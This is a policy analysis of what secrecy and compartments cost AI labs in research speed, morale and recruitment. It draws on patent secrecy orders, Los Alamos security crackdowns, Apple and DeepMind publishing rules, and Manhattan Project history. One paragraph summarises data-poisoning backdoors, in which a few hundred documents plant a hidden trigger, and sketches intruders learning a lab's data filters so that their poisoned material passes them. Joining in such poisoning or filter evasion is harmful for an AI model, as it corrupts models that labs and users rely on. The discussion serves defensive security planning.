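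Compartments also slow debugging. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, which comes to $480,000 a day. If the run fails and an engineer waits two days for permission to read another team's logs, the lab wastes close to $1 million of computing unless it can fill the machines with other work. The lab can avoid most of this waste by giving a few troubleshooters access in advance, but intruders then have more reason to target their accounts.

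The hardest loss to estimate is the useful combinations of results that nobody notices because nobody can see both. Suppose a lab has 60 recent results, any two of which might be useful together, for a total of 1,770 possible pairs. If managers sort the results into six closed compartments of ten, somebody can see both results in only 270 pairs, or about 15 percent. The share of useful pairs lost would be smaller than the remaining 85 percent, because useful pairs tend to come from related projects, which a sensible manager would put in the same compartment.

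Many pairs of researchers never meet even in an open lab. Furman, Kyle and colleagues (2005), in *Public & Private Spillovers, Location and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research*, cite Thomas Allen's 1977 suggestion that communication between researchers falls with the square of the distance between them. If that is right, doubling the distance between two teams cuts their communication to a quarter, even without secrecy.

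The last cost is errors that nobody outside the team can catch. If each of six team members has a 10 percent chance of noticing a bug, the chance that at least one does is 47 percent. If 20 outsiders also borrow the code and each has a 5 percent chance, the chance that someone notices rises to 81 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if people notice bugs independently, but the example shows why casual readers matter even when none of them is looking hard.

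Sometimes the error is deliberate. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe attacks in which someone plants poisoned data so that a model misbehaves when it sees a hidden signal. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to do this to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If only a few people can see the training data, fewer can notice anything odd in it. But giving fewer people access to the filtering code would make some attacks harder. Banerjee and Aarne imagine one in which intruders take over several engineers' accounts, work out how the company filters its data, and then publish material that will pass the filters.

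### What protection costs a company

In a 1997 article on organizational secrets, the management scholar Julia Liebeskind analyzed how companies stop valuable knowledge from leaking. They can restrict what employees may disclose, structure pay so that leaving is expensive, and isolate the people who know a secret from those who don't. She treated all three methods as costly, so a company should protect a piece of knowledge only if the protection is worth more than it costs.

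Her analysis is theoretical and gives no rate of loss, but it helps sort the measurements. Rules against disclosure mainly cut people off from outsiders, while isolation, as in a compartment, cuts them off from colleagues. Pay has little direct effect on what anyone can see. Most of the good evidence is about restrictions on outsiders, and the evidence on isolation inside a company is thinner.

### Secrecy orders on wartime patents

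The best-documented case of imposed secrecy began in July 1940, when Congress allowed the US patent office to order inventors to keep their applications secret if publishing them might harm public safety or defense. An inventor under such an order received no patent while it lasted, could not appeal, and could go to prison for up to two years for disclosing the invention. One reviewing agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but four agencies had to agree to lift it. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders and lifted almost all of them on November 30, 1945.

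Gross (2022) used that date as a natural experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. He identified 6,353 granted patents that had been under secrecy orders, and left out the Manhattan Project's because officials kept those secret for longer. He measured later work by counting the patents that cited each one.

Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would misleadingly suggest that secrecy helped research, because reviewers chose the more important inventions to keep secret. The secret patents eventually received about 2.5 more citations than typical patents from the same field and year, which averaged fewer than five. Gross instead compared secret patents by filing date, since an application from 1940 might stay secret for five years, while one from the spring of 1945 was released from secrecy within months.

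Among patents by inventors without a wartime research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the difference between the two years among other patents. Applications that reviewers considered but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy was responsible. The gap appeared in inventions from three to four years later and then faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed a generation of follow-on work, but the inventions were not permanently forgotten.

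Government research contractors showed no detectable loss. They could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, by stating the purpose and vouching for the recipients. This process, similar to reading someone in, may have preserved the most useful connections. But contractors also had a government customer for their work, which could also explain the result, and Gross's data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

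He also estimated how secrecy affected a firm's chance of patenting in the same field after the war. Each figure below compares a firm whose wartime applications in a field all became secret with one that had almost none secret, in percentage points, after allowing for their prewar records:

| Firms and other patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
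| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22 | −18 | −18 |
| Without a wartime research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| With a wartime research contract | +12 | +9 | +3 |

The estimates for larger firms and for contractors are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first figure implies a drop of about 33 points for a small firm with half its applications secret. Gross could not be sure whether such firms invented less or merely stopped applying for patents. He leaned toward less invention, because a change in patenting strategy should have shown up more among large firms.

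This part of Gross's study has little bearing on compartments in a company, because the secrecy orders took away a firm's right to profit from its invention as well as its freedom to talk about it. Gross searched Du Pont's product catalogs for new chemical terms from wartime patents, and almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. A company can still use work done inside a compartment, so the work keeps its commercial value.

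The citation results are more relevant, but they measure the effect of secrecy between organizations. A firm's own staff could presumably still build on its secret invention, and Gross found no effect on firms' citations of their own patents. An AI lab might conclude that it can stop publishing with little harm to its own research as long as its staff can still see everything. The evidence for this is weak, though, because firms rarely cited themselves (about 0.3 times per patent), so Gross could easily have missed a moderate effect.

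The secrecy did work, since new technical words from the secret patents became more common in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. This is one of the few cases with evidence of both the protection and the cost of secrecy.

### Restricted genes and engineered mice

Restrictions milder than secrecy orders can also reduce the use of research. In a 2013 paper, the economist Heidi Williams studied genes that Celera, a private company, sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Researchers could get Celera's data, but the company limited redistribution and charged for commercial use. By 2003 the public project had sequenced the same genes and made the data free. Williams compared Celera's genes with others and found that the restrictions had reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent. The effect persisted even though the restrictions had lasted only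 a couple of years.

This barrier stood between organizations, and anyone could get past it by accepting the terms, so it resembles an access-request form more than a sealed compartment. Some researchers evidently chose a different gene rather than negotiate, and an engineer who finds a folder locked may likewise choose a different problem rather than request access. But her request is free, and her employer can order the folder's owner to approve it. I would not use the 20 to 30 percent figure as an estimate of the research lost to a sealed compartment.

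 Celera's figure is better read as a warning that even a small obstacle can change what people work on.

Other kinds of restriction seem to matter less. In 2019 Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared successful and unsuccessful applications for patents on human genes and found that the patents had, on average, no important effect on later research. A patent must describe the invention publicly, so anyone could still read about a patented gene. This is a reason to think that access to information matters more than formal ownership, although the two studies also differ in method.

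DuPont held rights over two kinds of genetically engineered mice and limited how academic scientists could use and share them. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that largely removed those limits. Fiona Murray and her colleagues compared citations of the papers that first described these mice with citations of papers on other engineered mice, before and after the change. Follow-on research rose significantly for the DuPont mice, and most of the increase came from scientists taking the work in new directions.

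The mice were a research tool shared between universities, so the barrier was again between organizations. The pattern probably carries over to compartments within a company better than the size of the effect does. A project's access list usually includes the people working on its obvious next step, but leaves out people in other groups who would have used the result for something the project team hadn't considered.

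### Knowledge that crosses between drug programs

A few studies look inside companies. For *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* (1993), Henderson and Cockburn obtained internal data on individual research programs at ten large drug companies. They found that programs benefited from belonging to a larger and more diverse research effort, partly because scientists could use knowledge from one program in another. They called this an economy of scope. In the published version (1996), they concluded that larger efforts were more productive because of both economies of scale and economies of scope.

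These results show that programs gain something valuable from each other, but not how much they would lose if a company restricted the flow of information between them. Henderson and Cockburn (1994), in *Measuring competence?*, came closer to measuring that loss. They used counts of important patents to measure output at the ten companies, and compared it with organizational characteristics that help information move between scientific disciplines and disease areas. Companies with more of this movement were more productive. So were programs with more accumulated expertise in their own disease area, which is a point in favor of stable, specialized teams.

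This is the closest published evidence to a measurement of the effect of internal compartments, but it has obvious weaknesses. Nobody assigned companies to be open or closed, so a company whose scientists talk to each other may also be better managed in other ways. Information flow also depends on more than permission, since scientists with access to one another's notebooks may never read them.

*The Diffusion of Science-Driven Drug Discovery* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 1999) also linked higher research productivity after the late 1970s to companies that let their scientists publish and work with outside researchers. In Liebeskind's terms, those companies had relaxed their rules on disclosure. This is weak evidence about the effect of internal compartments, and successful companies may have published more because they could afford to.

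Furman and colleagues matched the patents of multinational drug companies in the 1980s with more than 8 million records of scientific publications. A company produced more patents in a disease area when public institutions within 35 miles of its laboratories published more papers on it, and fewer when nearby private companies did. The researchers suggest that a rival's success may discourage others from competing, or may use up the easiest discoveries.

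Two teams at one company can also compete for the same discoveries. Suppose one team has nearly solved a problem that a second team is starting on. If the second team can see this, it moves to something else, which saves the company from paying for the same work twice but may reduce the second team's patents that year. In a study that counted only each team's patents, this benefit of openness could look like a loss.

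### Privacy on a factory floor

The best-known evidence that visibility can hurt output is Ethan Bernstein's 2012 study of a very large mobile phone factory in China, where managers could see every production line. Researchers working undercover on the lines found that workers had invented faster methods but hid them when anyone was watching, because explaining an unapproved method was more trouble than it was worth. In a field experiment, Bernstein then had the factory hang curtains around some of the lines. Output on those lines rose by about 10 to 15 percent and stayed higher.

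The curtain study was an experiment inside a single company, so it is stronger evidence of cause than the drug studies. But the curtains hid workers only from managers and passersby. Workers inside could still see each other and lost no information they needed to build phones. A compartment, by contrast, limits what its members can learn about other teams and what other teams can learn from them.

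A research team may work better if nobody reads its half-finished experiments or asks about each failed run. A lab can allow that and still require the team to share code and results when they are ready. A permanent wall gives the same privacy but also keeps the finished result from everyone else. On the factory floor, too, a better method invented behind one curtain helped only that line until somebody told the others.

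Compartments don't reliably give people privacy either. Members of a defense special access program may face random polygraphs and yearly inspections, and a closed repository usually records who opened each file. A researcher in a strict compartment can be watched as closely as a worker in an open factory and still be poorly informed.

### What AI labs know about their own lost speed

No AI lab appears to have published a measurement of how much compartments slow its research. The available evidence is testimony, such as the complaints that OpenAI's tenting slowed collaboration, which City AM repeated without a figure. Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue's statement that labs "can't sacrifice velocity for security" is an opinion about what competition allows and includes no estimate of how much a particular control slows research.

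The physicist Leo Szilard blamed compartments for delaying the atomic bomb, but some secret aircraft projects were famously fast. The specialists RAND consulted disagreed about how much strict separation slows research. Researchers' own impressions are one-sided, because they notice refused requests but not the thefts that compartments prevent.

A lab can still work out how much a compartment would have to slow research before it stopped being worthwhile. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving about every eight months, a lab that falls a month behind needs roughly 9 percent more computing power to reach the same performance. At that rate, a rival that steals a technique that makes training 1.3 times as efficient gains about three months.

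Suppose the lab cares equally about losing a month and about a rival gaining one. A tent that delays the lab by a month is worth it only if it lowers the chance of that theft by more than about 33 percentage points. If the delay is a week, a reduction of about 8 points is enough. These thresholds fall if several rivals might get the technique. The calculation depends on a trend measured between 2012 and 2023.

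Labs could replace much of the guesswork in these estimates with data they already have. Access systems record when someone asks to join a project and when an owner replies, so a lab could report the typical wait. When a compartment opens to other teams, a reviewer could count the experiments those teams had repeated and the bugs that newcomers found in the first month. The logs would not include requests that researchers never made, so the lab would also have to ask them what they had given up on.

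A lab that opened several tents on the same day could copy Gross's design by comparing how often other teams reuse work from projects that had been closed for a year and from those closed for only a few weeks. If reuse of the longer-closed projects catches up within months, the tents mainly caused delay, but if it never does, the lab has also lost ideas.

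## Estimating the cost in morale and recruitment

Access rules also affect who wants to work for an organization and who stays. Economists can estimate part of this effect in money, because some scientists accept lower pay for a job with more freedom. The best-known estimate comes from *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999), based on a survey of biologists with PhDs about the job offers they were choosing between.

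### What biologists gave up to publish

Stern compared salaries across job offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get offers that both pay well and allow publishing, which would make a comparison between different scientists misleading. Between June 1998 and June 1999 he collected data on 223 offers made to 107 biologists, most of them finishing a first research post. He dropped jobs outside research and people with only one offer, which left 66 biologists with 166 offers.

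Across all the job offers, Stern found that salaries were about the same whether or not the employer allowed publishing. When he compared offers made to the same person, those that allowed publishing paid about 25 percent less. At that rate, an employer that bans publishing has to offer $80,000 to compete with $60,000 from one that allows it. The gap remained after he adjusted for stock options, promotion prospects and type of employer, but it shrank and became only marginally significant when he left out university jobs.

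More than 90 percent of the offers allowed publishing, and only 123 had usable salary data, so the estimate probably depends on a dozen or so offers that banned publishing. Companies that ban publishing may also be worse places to work in other ways, in which case the extra pay would compensate for those too.

The 25 percent is a price for publishing, whereas a compartment takes away access to colleagues' work. The survey has a little evidence closer to that, because the job offers that biologists ranked higher for internal research environment tended to rank lower on pay. But nobody seems to have estimated how much extra pay researchers would want for working in a sealed compartment.

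Stern's result also means that some of the higher productivity of drug companies that reward publication may come from lower salaries. If a company that encourages publishing pays its scientists 20 percent less, and salaries are two-thirds of its research budget, the same money hires about 15 percent more scientists. Stern calculated that this could explain about 40 percent of the productivity advantage that Henderson and Cockburn had found in companies that reward publication.

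People also differ widely around the average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who trained at top institutions, or who rated their own ability highly, wanted more money to give it up.

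A company can therefore keep secrets cheaply by hiring people who don't mind secrecy. Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence*, an earlier analysis of 1,400 life scientists, warned that such a company may end up with less able staff. An AI lab might not notice this for years, because every post would still be filled.

### The weapons laboratories after 1999

In March 1999 Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist whom investigators suspected of passing nuclear secrets to China. He had copied weapons data to portable tapes, and prosecutors charged him with 59 counts. He spent nine months in solitary confinement and then pleaded guilty to one count, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat*.

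In June 1999, a Special Investigative Panel led by former senator Warren Rudman concluded that the Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, combined science "at its best" with security "at its worst". But the panel also attributed the laboratories' vitality largely to their ability to attract talent widely.

Starting in November 1999, Congress barred most visitors from "sensitive" countries such as China and Russia until the Energy Department met certain conditions. Los Alamos stopped hiring foreign nationals the same month. In October 2000, Congress ordered polygraph tests for another 5,000 staff, although the department had asked it not to, bringing the total to nearly 20,000 (Pincus, 2000, *Energy Dept. Polygraph Program Expanded*).

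The episode is better evidence of how scientists react when outsiders suddenly tighten security and treat staff as suspects than of how compartments affect morale, because these measures were not compartments, which the weapons laboratories had used for decades.

Then, in spring 2000, two hard drives of nuclear weapons data went missing at Los Alamos and turned up behind a photocopier. Two former members of Congress, Baker and Hamilton (2000), reviewed the incident in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*. They wrote that the Lee case, a wildfire and the hard-drive investigation had together "devastated morale and productivity". Some staff had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers. Baker and Hamilton based their assessment on interviews and two group discussions, and gave no measure of productivity.

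John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, said in Route Fifty's *Lab focuses on retaining staff* (2000) that overall departures had not changed appreciably from the previous five years. He acknowledged losses in computer science but blamed private-sector jobs and cuts to research and travel money as much as security. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that the emphasis on punishment had driven out half of the computing staff in three years. Browne had a reason to play down the losses, and the employee may have exaggerated. Both were describing the height of the dot-com boom, when technology companies were offering stock options to the same staff.

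Hiring at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, fell from more than 400 people in 1999 to fewer than 100 in the first eight months of 2000. *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting* (Fleck, 2000) reports that a Sandia executive attributed the drop to budget problems, so it isn't strong evidence of a security effect.

The best sign that security measures hurt recruitment comes from Asian and Asian American scientists. A Los Alamos spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that the number and quality of applicants had held up, but that more people were refusing offers. Acceptances of the most desirable posts by Asians and Asian Americans had "virtually dried up". He gave no counts, but a budget cut is unlikely to explain a fall concentrated in one group.

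The freeze on hiring foreigners had little effect on the intake of postdoctoral researchers, because only three of the 56 applicants in December 1999 were foreign, according to Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000). But some university science departments drew half of their graduate students from abroad, so foreign scientists may already have stopped applying, in which case the applicant count would understate the loss of recruits.

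Former deputy defense secretary John Hamre led a commission that examined all of the Energy Department's laboratories and reported in 2002. His article "Science and Security at Risk," in *Issues in Science and Technology*, described a collapse of trust between security staff, who thought scientists did not take the threats seriously, and scientists, who thought security staff cared more about proving compliance than protecting secrets. The department had also applied its new rules to laboratories that did mostly unclassified work.

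The loss of trust harmed security as well as morale. Baker and Hamilton found that staff were afraid they could be prosecuted for reporting a mistake, and one employee said he no longer wanted to talk to anybody. A laboratory where staff hide lost disks is less secure than one with looser rules where staff report them.

### Suspicion by nationality

After Lee's arrest, the Association for Asian American Studies voted unanimously to urge Asian American scientists to boycott the national laboratories, according to The Daily Princetonian (2000). An Energy Department task force collected many reports of racial bias. In April 2001 the department's inspector general found no bias in the information his office reviewed, according to *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs* (Glanz, 2001).

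Both findings could be correct, because a colleague's remark or a manager's hesitation may leave no record for an inspector. Candidates also decide based on how they expect to be treated, so a laboratory can lose them even if its formal decisions are fair.

Restrictions tend to affect people they don't name. The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs* reported that scientists had become less likely to propose unclassified projects with foreign partners or hire postdocs from certain countries, because they did not know what the rules would be later. The restrictions covered only foreign citizens, but some Americans of Asian descent also felt under suspicion.

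Better data exist on a later campaign, the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018. It prosecuted suspected economic spies and academics who had not disclosed ties to China. The sociologist Yu Xie and his colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities in 2021 and 2022. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Many people who think about leaving never go, and the most upset scientists may have been more likely to respond. But the researchers also found that departures of these scientists from the United States rose markedly after 2018.

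The think tank MacroPolo looked at who wrote the papers at a leading 2022 machine-learning conference. Among the top researchers working at US institutions, slightly more had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. A rule like the June 2026 letter that cut off Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore affect many of an AI lab's best researchers.

### Apple's secrecy and its reversal

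Apple is the usual example of a company whose secrecy hurt its AI hiring. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2015 that Apple's researchers published almost nothing and kept a low profile at conferences. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that really strong people did not want to join a closed environment.

In October 2016 Apple hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor, to direct AI research. That December he told a machine-learning conference that Apple's researchers could now publish. The company released its first such paper within weeks and started a public journal for its machine-learning work the next year.

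Apple's managers evidently decided that the ban did more harm than good. But nobody outside the company knows how many candidates had refused offers because of it, and Apple was also raising its spending on AI at the time. Permission to publish didn't guarantee that researchers would stay. In 2025 Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's large AI models, left for Meta, which reportedly offered him a package worth more than $200 million. The change let Apple's researchers tell outsiders more, but colleagues on other Apple projects did not necessarily see any more than before.

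### Publishing limits and departures at AI labs

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. "Strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and authors had to persuade several reviewers. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing something like the transformer paper now. A former employee said that being unable to publish was a career killer, and the newspaper said the stricter review had contributed to some departures. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

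Researchers who use publications to get their next job have reason to object to limits on publishing. The objection may be weaker among those who already have a strong reputation or expect to stay. A six-month delay harms an author less than a ban, although someone else may publish the same idea first.

Figures on departures do not single out secrecy as the main cause. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated the share of staff who were still at each lab after two years:

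| Lab | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

Anthropic had been limiting knowledge of its most valuable techniques since 2023, and it had the highest retention. Meta, which published and released more of its AI work than the others, had the lowest. Pay, leadership and belief in the company's purpose also differ between these labs, so the table cannot show that compartments help retention. But if compartments drove people out in large numbers, Anthropic would be unlikely to have the highest retention.

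None of these labs has published separate counts of departures or refused offers for tented and open projects. The OpenAI staff who complained about tenting in 2025 said it slowed their work, not that they would leave over it.

### Staff who want tighter security

Some staff object to loose security. Reuters reported that some OpenAI employees had complained about it for years. Such employees may find it harder to work for a lab that protects its secrets poorly than for one with strict access lists.

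A Los Alamos employee asked Baker and Hamilton to keep people with the lower of the Energy Department's two clearances out of the weapons building, because he didn't want to work in a building "where we can't speak freely". A stricter outer boundary would have let him be more open with the colleagues inside it. Managers who treat every new restriction as a loss of openness will miss requests like this.

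Secrecy can also make a team closer. In a 2014 article and their later book *Secrecy at Work*, the organizational researchers Jana Costas and Christopher Grey argued that keeping a secret is a social process as well as a way to protect information. Sharing a secret marks who belongs to a group and may make members feel trusted and important. Costas and Grey drew on existing cases and theory and did not measure any gain in team performance.

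If a lab restricts its most exciting project to 40 people, they may be happier, but hundreds of their colleagues learn that managers did not choose them. A survey of only the project's members would then show good morale and miss most of the harm. It would also need to include people who asked to join and were refused.

### How to tell a complaint from a loss

People often object loudly to a new rule and then get used to it, so a lasting loss should show up in decisions as well as opinions. For example, strong candidates may turn down offers and give secrecy as the reason, or staff may transfer out of closed projects more often than out of open ones. Recruiters can record candidates' reasons when they decline, before anyone has a stake in the answer.

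Departures from a small compartment are hard to interpret. Suppose a compartment has 40 members and each normally has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a year. The lab should expect four departures, but chance alone would produce seven or more in about one year in ten. A manager who sees seven people leave cannot conclude much from the count. Pooling several compartments over two or three years, and comparing them with open teams that do similar work at similar pay, would give better evidence of whether compartments increase turnover.

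The lab should look separately at the groups a rule affects most, because a steady total can hide a collapse in one of them, as may have happened at Los Alamos. It should also track how many of their own security mistakes staff report. If reports fall sharply after a crackdown, staff may have become more careful or may have stopped admitting errors. A sample audit of access logs can show which.

Some losses last for years. According to Lab Manager, a National Research Council committee found about a decade after the crackdown that staff at the weapons laboratories were still strongly committed to their work, but that their relations with the agency overseeing them were strained enough to threaten the quality of the science.

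## Where to put the walls, from the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, wanted its staff divided into compartments at every site. When Los Alamos opened, its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded him to accept one strong outer wall around that site, with fairly free discussion inside. Groves kept the inner walls elsewhere, so both arrangements protected the same secret from the same enemies, though the work differed from site to site.

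### Groves's rule

In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves described compartmentalization as the heart of security. His rule was that each person should know everything the job required and nothing else. He applied it to whole sites as well as to individuals:

- The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago studied chain reactions and designed reactors.
- Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs.
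- Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium in reactors that the chemical company du Pont built.
- Los Alamos designed the bombs.

Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves alone knew about the whole project, so he or his few advisers had to notice any connection between sites.

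Groves also forbade discussion at Los Alamos of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago or Oak Ridge, although the laboratory vitally needed this information, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Los Alamos had to plan around those schedules because the bomb had to be ready when enough uranium or plutonium arrived.

### What Oppenheimer obtained

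Before Los Alamos, physicists at nine universities and institutes divided the early work on the bomb among themselves. By October 1942 the project's leaders had decided that even basic measurements suffered because nobody had brought them together. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, explain how the new laboratory's rules came about. Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume, had been an administrator at Los Alamos, so he may have favored the laboratory's side of the argument.

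Many recruits had done other secret war research and came away convinced that blocking information inside a laboratory was harmful. They also argued that physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve problems together, many of which nobody could predict. The Army accepted freedom inside the laboratory in return for harsher restrictions around it. This was one reason for choosing a remote mesa, where secrets were less likely to spread through the scientists' friends and professional contacts.

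Groves made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy within the laboratory. This kept the Army from controlling which scientists talked to each other and made one named person answerable for leaks.

Under the rules Oppenheimer had set by June 1943, staff could read a secret document if it would help them work more effectively or protect secrets more easily. Nobody regulated conversation, though managers urged people to think before speaking. Group leaders could give someone access to particular information, division leaders could recommend general access in writing, and the library kept a list of who could read what.

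The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium, where scientists heard about each other's work. Groves complained that speakers discussed too much of the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that the colloquium raised morale and helped solve difficult problems. Groves agreed to let it continue if only scientific staff attended, which excluded technicians. The rule did not exclude the spies Fuchs and Hall, who were both scientists.

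Some internal restrictions therefore remained. Badges were color-coded, and only white ones gave complete access, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Faces of Project Y*. Outlying test sites admitted only people whose names and badge numbers were on a list.

In exchange for their freedom, the scientists accepted restrictions on the rest of their lives. A fence nine and a half feet high surrounded the technical area, and a second one surrounded the town. From December 1943 censors read personal mail. Until the fall of 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. Inside, people were careless, and night patrols picked up about 30 unsecured documents a week.

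These terms did not satisfy Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, who resigned in April 1943. He thought the security rules would cut Los Alamos off from the rest of the project, and told Oppenheimer that they left him working with "three hands tied" behind his back, according to *Here's your damned organization chart*, a Los Alamos anniversary article. He was objecting to the walls between sites, which Oppenheimer had not removed.

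### Szilard's list of delays

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the Chicago laboratory, was the fiercest critic of compartments. He wanted to keep results from Germany without keeping them from colleagues. According to the historian Spencer Weart, he was at the center of the first arguments among physicists, which began in 1939, over whether to withhold nuclear research.

In February 1944 he drafted notes for a talk with Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organizer of wartime research. Szilard (1944), in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, blamed compartments for several specific delays:

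- **The small bomb.** From the fall of 1940, officials restricted discussion between two groups at Columbia University. Szilard and Enrico Fermi studied fission, while Harold Urey worked on separating uranium. Szilard thought that if they had talked freely, they would have realized that separated uranium could make a small bomb. The US government learned this from the British in mid-1941.
- **Uranium metal.** Nobody told Szilard that Urey's project had uranium tetrafluoride, a compound that magnesium can turn into pure metal. He could not try the method until 1942, when it worked in the first few experiments, and he thought he could have started in 1941.
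- **Plutonium.** In January 1942 officials told Szilard to stop talking to Edward Teller, whom they had not cleared. He blamed this for a six-month delay in recognizing how pure plutonium had to be.

He also complained about what Chicago scientists called the "question-answer game". If du Pont's planners asked how far apart reactors should be for safety, the scientists made the most pessimistic assumptions and suggested 10 miles. If they had known the whole problem, including the time and materials needed, they would have recommended a compromise. A correct answer can still lead to a bad decision when the person giving it doesn't know what following it would require.

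Szilard thought the greatest loss was the inventions nobody made, though he admitted he couldn't measure it. His list also mixes several grievances. The Teller episode was about clearance, and in the notes Szilard complains as much about officials excluding foreign-born scientists and ignoring expert advice. Free discussion might not have revealed the small bomb, since a British visitor in 1941 found Fermi interested in reactors rather than weapons.

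Some of Szilard's judgments were badly wrong. He gave the Hanford reactors and the gas-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge roughly even odds of working, and both worked. He also wrote that no scientist had ever betrayed the government he worked for in wartime, when Fuchs was already meeting a Soviet courier in New York. Groves had his own reasons to dismiss Szilard. According to the Department of Energy, he had disliked Szilard from the start and at worst regarded him as an enemy agent.

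The uranium metal case is the most convincing. Another team had the material Szilard needed, and he used it successfully soon after he learned they had it.

### Groves's claim that ignorance kept people working

Groves thought his rule made the project more efficient as well as safer. He wrote in his memoir that it made people "stick to their knitting" and reminded them that the aim was to produce a weapon, not to satisfy scientific curiosity. Goldberg (1995) wrote in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as one of many critical components. This makes his claim about efficiency more reasonable than the physicists allowed. Tens of thousands of people built and ran the Oak Ridge plants, and most of them could turn dials or pour concrete well without knowing about the bomb.

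The claim holds up less well for jobs that require judgment. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalled taking over a group of young Army technicians who ran calculations on IBM punch-card machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to explain the work. The technicians then began working nights and inventing better methods, and they finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times their earlier rate.

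Feynman credited the explanation for the ninefold gain, but he had also replaced a supervisor who had been neglecting the group, and the group had begun running two or three problems at once. The explanation probably helped a good deal, but it can't account for the whole gain.

Walls also delayed a useful connection between projects. The Navy was developing another way to enrich uranium, called thermal diffusion, largely apart from Groves's project. According to the official history *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), Oppenheimer realized in the spring of 1944 that the process could supply slightly enriched uranium to the Oak Ridge plants. Groves ordered a thermal diffusion plant that summer. Rivalry between the Army and Navy also contributed to the delay.

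### The Oak Ridge safety failure

The clearest harm came from keeping staff at Oak Ridge ignorant of the physics of the material they were making. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small amount of uranium, so many neutrons escape that the reaction dies out. Above a certain amount, called the critical mass, the reaction sustains itself.

Water greatly reduces the critical mass of uranium-235, because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. The critical mass is roughly 50 kilograms for a bare metal sphere, but less than 1 kilogram when the uranium is dissolved in water at the most dangerous concentration.

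Army officials knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, which Feynman remembered as about 20 kilograms. They reasoned that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much purified material at once. They did not know about the effect of water. Los Alamos physicists did, but they didn't know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium.

Staff at Oak Ridge kept making mistakes when they measured how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting to correct them. The Army at first refused, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place. When he finally went, Segrè happened to see workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution through the plant. He asked whether they planned to handle purified uranium the same way, and they said they did.

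Oppenheimer told Segrè to inspect the whole plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts. Robert Christy's group worked on solutions and Feynman's on dry powder in boxes. Christy fell ill, so Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. There he found that Segrè had missed boxes stored on the other side of a wall from a large stack. The arrangement was dangerous because neutrons can pass through a wall, so the two stacks could act as one.

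The remedy was to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes further apart. Before the meeting, a lieutenant told Feynman that the colonel wanted him to explain only these rules, not how neutrons worked. Feynman objected that people could not follow the rules reliably without understanding them. For example, a worker told to separate boxes in one room would have no reason to check the next room.

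Feynman said, as Oppenheimer had instructed, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant unless the staff there were fully informed. The colonel thought for about five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to calculate the dangers, and engineers began redesigning the plant. The staff learned how to prevent a chain reaction, which did not require knowing how to build a bomb.

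Feynman told this story some thirty years later in a lecture full of jokes, and he may well have embellished the dialogue. The Department of Energy's account supports the background, including the barriers between sites and the travel rules. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, a tourism article, dates the visit to 1944 and places it at the Y-12 plant.

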